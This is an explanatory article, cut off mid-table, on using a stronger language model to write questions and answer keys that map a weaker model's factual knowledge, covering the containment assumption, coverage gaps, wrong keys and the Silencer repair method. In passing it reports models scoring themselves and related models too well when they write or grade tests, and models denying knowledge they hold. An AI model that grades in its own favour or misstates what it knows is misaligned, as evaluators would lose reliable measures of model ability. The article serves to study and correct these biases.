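# Using a stronger AI model to map what a weaker model knows, and where the method fails

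## What it means for one model to map another's knowledge

A large language model stores the facts it learns during training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody can read the facts directly from those numbers. The usual way to test whether a model knows a particular fact is to ask it, without access to documents or web search, and compare its reply with a correct answer. Repeating this for many facts gives a map of what the model knows. People used to write the questions, but now another language model, usually a larger or newer one, often writes them.

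The examiner is the model that writes the questions, and the target is the model being tested. A probe is one question for the target, together with an answer key and a grading rule. The answer key is the answer the test records as correct, which may be false. The knowledge boundary divides the facts a model can reliably produce from those it cannot. In this field, "probe" can also mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, as in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025). "Internal classifier" is a clearer name for that tool, which, unlike a question, requires access to the model's inner workings.

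Asking the target directly what it knows is simpler but unreliable. Chen, Liang and colleagues (*Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, 2024) asked a small Llama 2 chat model whether it knew the answers to trivia questions, and it recognised only 7.5% of the ones it could not answer. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, admitted ignorance on 51.5% of the facts it lacked when asked in Arabic and 5.0% when asked in English. Models can also deny knowing things they do know. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed ignorance when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question.

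### Three jobs for an examiner

Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, proposed the model examiner to fix a grading problem. In a pilot, they had GPT-4, then a leading model, judge another model's answers to questions from an existing dataset, and 18 of 100 judgements were wrong. They attributed the errors mainly to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge, so they had GPT-4 write the questions as well and told it to stick to subjects it understood thoroughly. Human experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of these questions and found them all correct.

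Restricting an examiner model to topics it understands may improve its grading, but the test then leaves out all other topics. Bai and colleagues themselves list poor coverage as a drawback of relying on a single examiner.

Mapping a model's knowledge involves three separate jobs: writing the questions, supplying the answer key and grading the replies. Question-writing mostly fails by leaving facts out, and the score doesn't show which facts are missing. If the answer key is wrong, the target loses a point for a true answer or gains one for making the same mistake as the examiner. Grading can fail even when the question and key are sound, because a correct reply may be worded differently from the key. Aijaz and colleagues graded by matching text, and in a pilot they counted 6 of 200 facts as known in English. After they added alternative names for the answers, the count rose to 30.

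Experiments support the separation. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied why models score too well on tests they wrote themselves, changing one component at a time. One condition kept human-written questions but used the model's own answer key. Wrong keys accounted for about two thirds of the excess score in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding. The choice and phrasing of questions accounted for the rest. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that in translation tests, the bias towards a model was larger when it both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it.

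Projects differ in which tasks they give the examiner model. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses the examiner only to write questions, because its search method measures the target's uncertainty from the target's own output. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-2.5-Pro to turn Wikipedia passages into questions and answer keys and to grade the replies, and also included it among the thirteen models tested. Aijaz and colleagues did not test the model that generated their questions.

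### What "knows" can mean

Mapping a model's knowledge requires a rule for when a fact counts as known, which is hard to set because a model may recall a fact under one wording but not another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented countries and their capitals. One model first saw a set of practice facts in five formats, including questions and dialogue, while the other saw the same facts only as plain statements. Both then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both models completed nearly every new fact correctly when prompted with "The capital of X is". When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the model with varied practice got 97.7% right and the other got none. A tester who used only the second wording would conclude that one model knew almost all the facts and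 the other knew none, although both had learned them about equally well.

That is an extreme case, and commercial models meet facts in far more varied forms. But a milder version appears in the largest models. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had each model answer every question eight times. A question's grade is the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones together. On their definitions:

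- A model *encodes* a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage leading up to the fact.
- A model *knows* a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four of a set of plain questions, which vary the wording and ask about the fact from both ends.

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on which part of it the question asks for. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", which means writing intermediate text before the answer.

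The target model's settings matter as well as the question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 answers per question from the same models with reasoning on and off. In every case, reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and sometimes nearly doubled it. The gain did not come mainly from working things out step by step. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

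The language of a question has a similar effect, though only on facts the model knows. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower on facts about Britain and the United States when the questions were in Nigerian languages instead of English. Scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 ranged from 6 points lower to 3 points higher. On facts about Nigeria, letting the models reply in English changed their scores by at most 2 points, which suggests that they did not know the facts they missed.

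A model may also produce a fact only sometimes, or so rarely that ordinary testing misses it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never came up, yet an internal classifier scored it above every wrong answer the model had given. They treat knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and counting the fraction of pairs in which the correct one scores higher.

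### Categories of knowledge

Xiao and colleagues call the knowledge boundary "underdefined", and a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, tries to define it. Each fact has a set *Q* of question–answer pairs that express it. A tester can use only a subset of them, *Q̂*. A model passes a pair if the probability it gives to the right answer, *P*(*a* | *q*), exceeds a threshold *ε*. These definitions yield four categories.

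- **Prompt-agnostic known:** the model passes every pair in *Q̂*.
- **Prompt-sensitive known:** the model passes at least one pair in *Q* but fails at least one in *Q̂*.
- **Model-specific unknown:** the model fails every pair in *Q*, although people know the fact.
- **Model-agnostic unknown:** no human knows it, so *Q* is empty.

These categories correspond to three nested boundaries. The outward boundary contains the prompt-agnostic facts, the parametric boundary adds the prompt-sensitive ones, and the universal boundary includes everything people know.

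The definitions are clear, but a test cannot always apply them. If a map uses one question per fact, a single correct answer is enough to classify the fact as prompt-agnostic. Failures are harder to interpret because a fact is a model-specific unknown only if the model fails under every possible wording, which no finite set of questions can establish. An examiner can trace only the outward boundary with questions, so "unknown" on such a map means that the target did not produce the fact under the test's conditions.

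Aijaz and colleagues argue that the model lacks the facts they label unknown, partly because the correct answer never appeared in eight tries for 91–98% of them. An internal classifier also separated these facts from known ones. Given what Gekhman and colleagues found with 1,000 tries, the inference seems a little too strong, though Aijaz and colleagues add that whether the knowledge is really missing hardly matters in practice.

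The last category can include questions with no settled answer, such as "Are there limits to human creativity?", which Wang and Lu place beyond their targets' knowledge. A target's uncertainty about such a question is weak evidence of which facts it lacks.

In practice many maps use just three labels, known, weak and unknown, according to how often the target answers correctly over repeated samples.

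### Why make such a map, and why use a stronger model

A map of what a model knows can help developers choose training data. Earlier research that Aijaz and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. A developer with a map could instead train the model to answer when it knows a fact and express doubt when it does not, although their study did not train a model this way. It also matters whether the model never stored a fact or stored it but cannot recall it. Calderon and colleagues point out that the first problem calls for changes to the model's initial training, such as a bigger model or better data, and the second calls for work at a later stage.

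A system could also use a map to decide when to decline a question or look the answer up. Aijaz and colleagues simulated this with Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, letting the model answer a question only if its answer in a separate trial was correct. Confident wrong answers fell from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while correct answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%. If a perfect search tool handled the rest, accuracy would reach 87.3%. The simulation checked each trial answer against the answer key, which a deployed system would not have, so the figures are best read as an estimate of how much a very good map, made in advance, would help.

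A map can also be used to judge what a user could learn from the model. Gekhman and colleagues note that knowledge a model holds but does not normally disclose could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Even a fact the model rarely produces may count for this purpose, since a patient user can ask fifty times. A map that is good enough for choosing training data may therefore be too coarse for judging risk.

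All of these uses need many questions, and human-written tests are slow and expensive to build. Xu and colleagues observe that models now saturate public leaderboards within months of a test's release. A model examiner is cheaper and can cover many subjects. Bai and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions across 1,000 domains. A model examiner can also adapt its questions to the target, unlike a fixed list. In one of their examples, the target correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices. GPT-4 then asked what advantages silicon has for that purpose, and the target replied that it was a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth. The first answer alone would have made the target look better informed than it was.

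A stronger model seems the natural choice for mapping another model's knowledge because its questions should cover more subjects and its answer keys should contain fewer mistakes.

### The containment assumption

The method assumes that the examiner knows every fact the target knows. If so, questions that cover everything the examiner knows will also cover everything the target knows.

Wang and Lu make a similar assumption. Their examiner is GLM-4-9B, and their targets are two older models from the same developer and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They "assume that GLM-4-9B has a wider knowledge boundary", citing its size and broader coverage, but do not test this. Even if they are right, a wider boundary does not imply containment, because one model can know more facts than another and still lack some that the other has.

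The assumption that the stronger model knows whatever the weaker one knows is most plausible for two sizes of the same model. Aijaz and colleagues found that of the facts unknown to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4, 98% were also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter version. Much of that overlap is expected, because the smaller model lacked about 88% of all the facts. By a rough calculation, the remaining 2% make up about one in seven of the facts that the smaller model could produce with any regularity, though some of those will be noise in the labels.

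Suppose an examiner and a target from different developers are tested on 1,000 facts. The examiner knows 600, the target knows 400, and both know 360. The examiner alone therefore knows 240, the target alone knows 40, and neither knows the other 360. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of facts both know divided by the number at least one knows, here 360/640, or 0.56. Aijaz and colleagues measured overlaps of 0.16 to 0.61 between model families on their Arab-culture facts, so the example is towards the high end of that range. A low score does not by itself rule out containment, where the examiner knows everything the target knows, because the score is also low when the target knows far fewer facts than the examiner. In this example, full containment would give 400/600, or 0.67.

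## Writing the questions, and what the examiner leaves out

An examiner can draw its questions from its own memory or from documents that the target cannot see during the test. Using memory takes less work, but it limits the test to facts the examiner knows. Documents remove that limit, but they have gaps too.

### Questions from memory

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from memory on subjects taken from Google Trends' list of categories. The test was too easy to separate the better models. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of the questions, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 96.5%.

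The test also measured more than factual knowledge. Only 22% of the questions were about a specific fact, such as which organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook, and the rest required explanation or analysis. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B with extra training on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, scored 96.5% on the whole test. LLaMA-13B scored 54.3%, even with five worked examples in its prompt. On the fact questions, the scores were much closer, at 89.9% and 83.9%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra training mainly taught the model how to answer and added little knowledge. Mapping which facts a model knows therefore requires questions with short factual answers.

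Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let the examiner choose the subjects too. Their program keeps an archive of past tasks. In each round the examiner is given a random sample from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as code with instructions and a scoring rule. If the proposal is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the archive, the examiner discards it. Otherwise the target attempts the tasks and the results go into the archive.

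With GPT-4o as both examiner and target, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups. Human raters judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Runs with different random seeds ended with similar collections, though about a fifth of proposals still counted as new at the end. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the examiner for the same target, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, some of them in areas GPT-4o had missed entirely, such as designing languages across cultures. An examiner can evidently produce consistent results across runs and still leave a lot out, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several examiners.

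They also gave GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama3-8B, and describe its performance as almost entirely a subset of GPT-4o's. This gives only limited support to the containment assumption, because GPT-4o wrote all the tasks. The comparison could not detect an ability of Llama3-8B's that GPT-4o would never write a task to test.

### Why the score comes out too high

Those tasks mostly test skills, but the same problem arises with facts, where its size is easier to work out. The earlier example had 1,000 facts, divided between the two models like this:

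| | Target knows | Target does not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner knows | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Examiner does not know | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the examiner writes one question for every fact it knows, it asks 600 questions and the target gets 360 right, a score of 60%. But the target actually knows 400 of the 1,000 facts, or 40%, and the examiner never asks about the 40 facts that only the target knows.

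To see the general rule, pick a fact at random from the list. Let *E* be the event that the examiner knows it and *T* the event that the target does. The tester wants *P*(*T*). A test written from memory instead estimates *P*(*T* | *E*), the probability that the target knows a fact given that the examiner knows it. The definition of conditional probability gives the difference:

*P*(*T* | *E*) − *P*(*T*) = [*P*(*T* and *E*) − *P*(*T*) × *P*(*E*)] / *P*(*E*)

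The expression in square brackets is the covariance of the two models' knowledge. It is positive when the models share more facts than chance would produce, and the score is then too high. In the example, chance alone would give an overlap of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24% of the facts. The actual overlap is 36%, so the score is too high by 0.12/0.6, or 20 percentage points. (With the roles reversed, the error is larger still.)

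If the two models' knowledge were uncorrelated, the score would be right, but the map would miss more of what the target knows. The models would share 240 facts, so the target would score 240/600, or 40%, and the examiner would not ask about the 160 facts that only the target knows.

If the containment assumption held, the examiner would know all 400 of the target's facts and would ask about each one. The record of what the target knows would then be complete, but the score would rise to 400/600, or 67%, which is too high. A more knowledgeable examiner would reduce the error. One that knew 900 of the facts, including all of the target's, would give 400/900, or 44%. The error disappears only when the examiner knows every fact on the list.

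Real models' knowledge seems to be positively correlated. Aijaz and colleagues found more overlap than chance would produce between two sizes of Gemma-4, but those models are from the same family. The evidence for models in general is less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard and 60% on another. Both rates were at least about twice the baseline, and more accurate models agreed more often. Shared mistakes don't prove shared knowledge, but models that make the same mistakes have probably learned from similar material.

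### What a model writes about unprompted

The expected score is 60% if the examiner is equally likely to ask about any fact it knows, but in practice famous facts come up more often. Suppose that 200 of the examiner's 600 facts are famous, and that the target knows 180 of these and 180 of the other 400. If three quarters of the questions are about famous facts, the expected score is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 45%, or 79%, which is almost double the true figure.

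In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much models know but don't include in their answers. They asked ChatGPT-4o for 20 mathematical theorems, repeated the request 30,000 times and checked the names against reference sites. The model produced 702 distinct theorems. They then estimated how many more would appear with 100 times as many requests, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or a few times. If many theorems appear just once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The estimated total was 1,189, so ChatGPT-4o had named about 59% of the theorems it could.

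According to their summary, models typically express 20–50% of what they know. In the detailed results, which cover nine models and four overlapping categories of mathematics and disease, the share ranges from 19% to 100%, with a median of 58%. The estimate covers only what repeating the same request would eventually bring out, and a direct question might reveal more.

The weaker model sometimes produced the longer list. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters named 1,035 theorems, far more than ChatGPT-4o. A model can be reliable on a subject and still repeat the same examples, so a tester who picks the strongest available examiner may get accurate questions on a narrow range of facts.

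Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, studied which subjects models choose when they write a whole encyclopedia from memory. Each of three models first wrote an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects linked in it, and continued from the links in those. Filters removed duplicates and generic terms. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each. Among the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three collections, which is about a sixth of each model's subjects and 7.3% of all the subjects covered by at least one model.

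Saeed and Razniewski interpret the low overlap as a real difference in knowledge, which seems too strong. The comparison cuts each collection off at 120,000 articles, and GPT-5-mini went on to write hundreds of thousands more, so a missing subject may have been further down the queue. A model's output also varies between runs. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) used a similar procedure to collect facts about ancient Babylon, running GPT-4.1-mini ten times with the same starting point and the randomness setting at zero. On average, the Jaccard index for the named people, places and things in two runs was only 0.33, hardly higher than the 0.27 for runs by different models. Both figures count only exact name matches. When they also counted near-identical names, the average share of entries with a match was 58% for reruns and 50% for different models.

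A single run therefore produces only part of what a model could write, and that part leans towards famous subjects. Giordano and Razniewski found that the index rose from 0.22 for entries absent from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to 0.51 for the most popular quarter. The prompt language mattered much more than the model. Across ten languages, the index was 0.06 after translation into English, though translation errors account for some of the drop. An examiner working from memory should cover more if the tester runs it repeatedly and in several languages.

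The same technique could reach facts that only the target knows if the target writes the encyclopedia and the examiner turns its claims into questions. Someone must then check the claims. In *LLMPEDIA*, which describes the project's public website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) caution that some of the subjects may not exist and that omitting a fact is not evidence that the model lacks it.

Even a perfect list from the target would not correct the percentage. In the example, it would add the 40 missing facts to the examiner's 600, and the target would then score 400/640, or 62.5%. The score would fall to 40% only if the questions also covered the 360 facts that neither model knows. A panel of examiners, as Lu and colleagues recommend, would supply some of these, but any that no panel member knows have to come from outside the models.

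### Questions from documents

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, gave the examiner what they call privileged information, meaning material that it can use and the target cannot. For history, economics and science this was Wikipedia. For mathematics it was software that computes the answers, and for other languages a translation system. The examiner was GPT-4 Turbo. For a factual subject the program works as follows:

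1. The examiner proposes five topics, such as important events in the Second World War.
2. The program drops any topic that is not "salient", which here means that its Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views.
3. For each remaining topic, the program retrieves relevant Wikipedia articles, and the examiner uses them to write 50 questions with answers. Each question must be answerable by someone without the article.
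4. A target answers the questions without the articles, and the program records its accuracy.
5. The examiner sees the accuracy on every topic so far and proposes five more, with instructions to look for harder ones.

After eight rounds, the program tests 17 models on the proposed topics and picks the topic with the best overall score. The examiner then writes a larger set of questions on it. The overall score combines three quantities. Let *v* be the list of the models' accuracies on a topic.

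- **Difficulty** is 1 − max(*v*), the error rate of the best model.
- **Separability** is the average distance of the accuracies from their mean.
- **Novelty** is 1 − *r*. A regression predicts each model's accuracy on the topic from its results on existing tests, and *r* is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

If three models score 90%, 60% and 30%, for example, difficulty is 0.1 and separability is 0.2. Novelty is 0 if the topic ranks the models exactly as the older tests predict. The program looks for the salient topic that maximises

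*J* = novelty + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × separability,

with *β*₁ = 1 and *β*₂ = 10, which puts the three terms on a similar scale.

The results for economics show what each part contributes. The human-written questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Economics questions | Difficulty | Separability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (MMLU) | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
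| AutoBencher without Wikipedia | 0.0 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| AutoBencher without accuracy feedback | 0.206 | 0.021 | 0.34 |
| Full AutoBencher | 0.321 | 0.026 | 0.43 |
| Full AutoBencher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examiner | 0.591 | 0.034 | 0.43 |

When GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions from memory, a later version of the same model and Claude 3 Opus both answered every question correctly, and the median model scored 95%. When it wrote them from Wikipedia, the best of the 17 models got 32% wrong. The later GPT-4 Turbo was one of the 17, so the examiner probably could not have answered some of its own questions without Wikipedia. Errors in the answer key explain little of the difference, since human checkers rejected only about 3% of the economics answers.

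Using documents thus solves the problem that made Bai and colleagues' test so easy. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored at least 97% on that test and about 60% on theirs. But neither figure measures how much ChatGPT knows. AutoBencher is good for finding gaps but poor for measuring how common they are, because it keeps the topics on which models do badly. Its scores are therefore too low as estimates of general knowledge, while scores on questions written from memory tend to be too high.

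The program found some surprising gaps. Gemini Pro ranked about sixth among the models on the human-written economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, went from about eighth to second. Such reversals may be rare, since the program was looking for unexpected rankings, but they suggest that a generally stronger model can be a worse judge of a particular subject.

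### Gaps that documents leave

In AutoBencher, the examiner chooses topics from memory and receives documents only at the third step. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues observed in early trials that it tended to propose well-known topics. Accuracy feedback steers it towards harder ones, but it can still propose only topics it can recall. The threshold of 500,000 views then removes the more obscure suggestions. That filter makes sense for a test of important knowledge, but a map of everything a model knows also needs the obscure topics, because two models are most likely to differ on them.

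A test built on Wikipedia would miss some of what a model knows. Of 1,000 subjects that Saeed and Razniewski picked at random from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, only 567 had a Wikipedia article. The other 433 may not all be real, but a search of vetted websites found usable evidence for 311 of them, which supported 57.6% of the model's claims and contradicted 0.6%. Saeed and Razniewski also point out that Wikipedia leans towards Western subjects, has a gender skew and under-represents the Global South. A tester might particularly want to know how a model performs on the subjects Wikipedia under-represents.

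The examiner also chooses which sentences of a document to turn into questions. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) examined this choice because a login system might use such questions to check a person's identity. ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote 20 questions on each of three documents, and both drew disproportionately on the beginning and end. Three documents are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern matches earlier findings on how models summarise text. The opening of an encyclopedia article usually holds the best-known facts, so questions drawn mostly from it will probably be easier than questions drawn evenly from the whole article.

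Examiners can also go wrong in the other direction. The topic "Late Permian extinction" had 1.6 million views and easily passed AutoBencher's salience test, but one of the questions asked how far the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter fell below normal. A topic can be popular without anyone caring about that particular fact. Another question asked for a byproduct of Ford's large pay rise for his workers, and the recorded answer was that they could now afford to become customers. A target that answered "fewer workers quit" would also be right, since lower staff turnover was a famous result of the policy. If that answer were marked wrong, the fault would lie with the vague question, which the examiner wrote with one particular sentence in view.

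### Fixing the list of facts first

Most of these problems arise because the examiner chooses what to ask. The simplest remedy is for the tester to list facts from a source outside both models, such as a database, then pick from the list at random and give the examiner one fact at a time. The examiner only turns each fact into a clear question. Such a list can be very large, as with Aijaz and colleagues' 791,060 facts about Arab culture.

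In the running example, a random sample of 100 facts from the full 1,000 would give a score of about 40%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is much closer to the truth than the 60% the examiner gets by asking about all 600 facts it knows. The sample would also contain about four of the 40 facts that only the target knows, which is enough to show that such facts exist. To find most of them, the tester would have to ask about the whole list.

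A random sample will contain few facts from any small category, so it makes sense to divide the list first, for instance by popularity, region or language, and sample each part separately. The tester can then report a score for each part and an overall score weighted by the parts' sizes. Facts from the target's own encyclopedia can form another part, but they need a separate score because the target will do well on facts it supplied.

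A fixed list can also omit subjects. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looked for missing subjects in MMLU by using concepts extracted from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Pairs of concepts that almost never occurred together suggested possible omissions, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. Anyone can check a written list this way before the test, but when an examiner writes questions from memory, there is nothing to check until it has written them.

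The list keeps the score accurate only if the examiner has to write a question for every fact on it. Testers often want to remove doubtful questions. If they kept only those whose answers the examiner can confirm from its own knowledge, they would discard the 400 facts in the example that the examiner does not know, and the score would go back to 60%. The examiner should instead check each question against the source of the fact, and the tester should record how many questions the examiner rejects in each part of the list.

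## Wrong answer keys and the advantage of related models

Even a well-chosen list of questions produces a false map if the recorded answers are wrong. An examiner that writes the answer key from memory records its own mistakes as correct answers, which penalises targets that answer correctly and rewards those that make the same mistakes.

Suppose an examiner writes 500 questions and gets the key wrong on 50. Two targets each know 200 of the answers, including 10 of the 50. Each earns 190 points for what it knows, because the key marks those 10 correct answers wrong. One target comes from the examiner's model family and repeats its error on 20 of the other 40 badly keyed questions, while the other target is unrelated and repeats the error on only 2.

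| | Related target | Unrelated target |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it knows | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Known facts marked wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Shared mistakes marked right | 20 | 2 |
| Score | 210 (42%) | 192 (38.4%) |
| Wrong entries on the map | 30 | 12 |

The error in the score is the share of questions on which the target repeats the examiner's mistake, minus the share on which the target is right and the key is wrong. The related target's score is therefore 4% − 2% = 2 percentage points too high. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the score, but the map contains both. If the related target had repeated only 10 mistakes, its score would have been correct, but the map would still have had 20 wrong entries.

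Wrong keys penalize a target most when it knows more than the examiner. A target that knew all 500 answers would score 90%, while an exact copy of the examiner would score 100%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this pattern on a leaderboard of 71 models when one model's answers served as the key for all the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low. When a stronger model examines a weaker one, wrong keys will therefore usually overstate what the target knows.

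### Measuring the advantage

To measure how much a model gains on its own test, a tester has to allow for some tests being easier than others. Yuan and colleagues do this by dividing the model's score, *s*, by the average score of *K* reference models on the same test:

*R* = *K* × *s* / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ)

A model's self-bias is its *R* on the test it wrote minus its *R* on a human-made test. Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%. On the human-made test, the model scores 50% and the reference models also average 50%. The model's *R* is 1.1 on its own test and 1.0 on the human-made test, so its self-bias is 0.1.

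Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding and took all the others' tests. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. One model, with a self-bias of 0.39, raised the mathematics average considerably. The other six averaged about 0.06, and one of them was slightly negative. Some of the models were probably trained on the human-made tests, which would raise their *R* on those tests and hide part of their self-bias.

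To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues built three hybrid tests, each of which took only one ingredient from the model.

| Ingredient from the model | Rest of the test | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subject matter | Wording and key from o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human-written questions and key | 0.021 | 0.006 |
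| All three (full self-bias) | None | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The figures for wrong keys, 67% and 80%, are shares of the sum of the three separate biases. That sum is larger than the full self-bias, by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding, so the effects evidently overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide. The table shows the effect of wrong keys more directly, since the model's key alone produced a bias almost as large as the full self-bias.

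The subject-matter figures are the least certain. Hiring people to reword every model's questions and write the answer keys would have cost too much, so OpenAI's o3-mini did both. Two of the seven models also came from OpenAI, and any mistakes they share with o3-mini would appear as an advantage in subject matter.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, score at least as well on keys they wrote themselves as on keys from a randomly chosen model in the group. Suppose model A answers a question "Lima" 70% of the time and "Quito" 30% of the time, and model B does the reverse. If A writes the key and then takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. If B writes the key, A's answer matches with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. These probabilities are the same whichever answer is true. The proof covers only the average, and a model whose answers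 vary can do better on another model's key. For example, a model that answers "Lima" 60% of the time and "Quito" otherwise matches its own key 52% of the time, but it matches 60% of the time if the key comes from a model that always answers "Lima".

### Repairing a test with several examiners

The repair method that Yuan and colleagues propose, Silencer, uses several examiners to offset one another's biases:

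1. Each examiner lists the features its questions should vary in, such as topic. It then combines all the examiners' lists into one and writes questions from that.
2. A randomly chosen examiner rewords each question.
3. All the examiners answer each question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then settles on a key.
4. The program merges the tests, taking more questions from some than from others. A test gets more weight if models' scores on it correlate closely with their scores on the merged test. The program recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

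The mathematics results show what the steps contribute. The last column is the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-made one.

| Mathematics tests | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Steps 1–3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Steps 1–3, tests merged equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All steps | 0.014 | 0.939 |

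Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method uses about 30% more tokens.

Merging the tests removes most of the self-bias. Much of this reduction is probably dilution, since with five examiners a model wrote only about a fifth of the questions it faces. The answer keys hardly improve, with o3-mini judging 87.7% correct before the repair and 89.2% afterwards.

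Silencer therefore spreads the effect of wrong keys more evenly across models but leaves most of the wrong keys in place. That is enough to rank models, as Yuan and colleagues set out to do, but a map of individual facts would still contain the wrong answer for about one question in nine.

### When the key does not come from memory

If wrong answer keys cause most of the advantage, it should shrink when the key comes from another source. Translation tests need no key, since a grader can score each translation directly. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated the texts into English. They compared each model's average rank (first to third) on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests.

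| Places gained on its own test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, separate software grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each model came first on the test it both wrote and graded. But GPT-4.1 gained more when it only graded translations of human-written texts (0.44 places) than when it did both jobs, so the biases from writing and grading don't simply add together.

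Xu and colleagues attribute the writing advantage to repetition. When a model writes in a language it knows poorly, it reuses a few patterns of its own, which it then translates better than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba were highly repetitive, compared with none of Claude's. When the models wrote in English and translated into those two languages, no model gained more than 0.15 places. By analogy, an examiner may favour itself most on obscure subjects, where it has little knowledge to draw on.

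The study's results were better for the usual arrangement, in which the examiner is much stronger than the target. When the same three models tested three weaker open models, they largely agreed on the ranking, except that GPT-4.1 favoured Qwen3-32B.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLLM*, tested models on about 21,000 questions about Chinese and American public policy. The answers come from policy documents, and outside experts who checked 120 questions judged 96.1% of the answers correct. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Qwen-3 acted as examiners, and seven models took the tests. Some tests had questions from all three examiners, some from two and some from one. These are the percentage scores of the three examiners as targets, with each model's score on its own questions in bold:

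| Target | All three examiners | GPT-4o's questions | Claude-4-Sonnet's questions | Qwen-3's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
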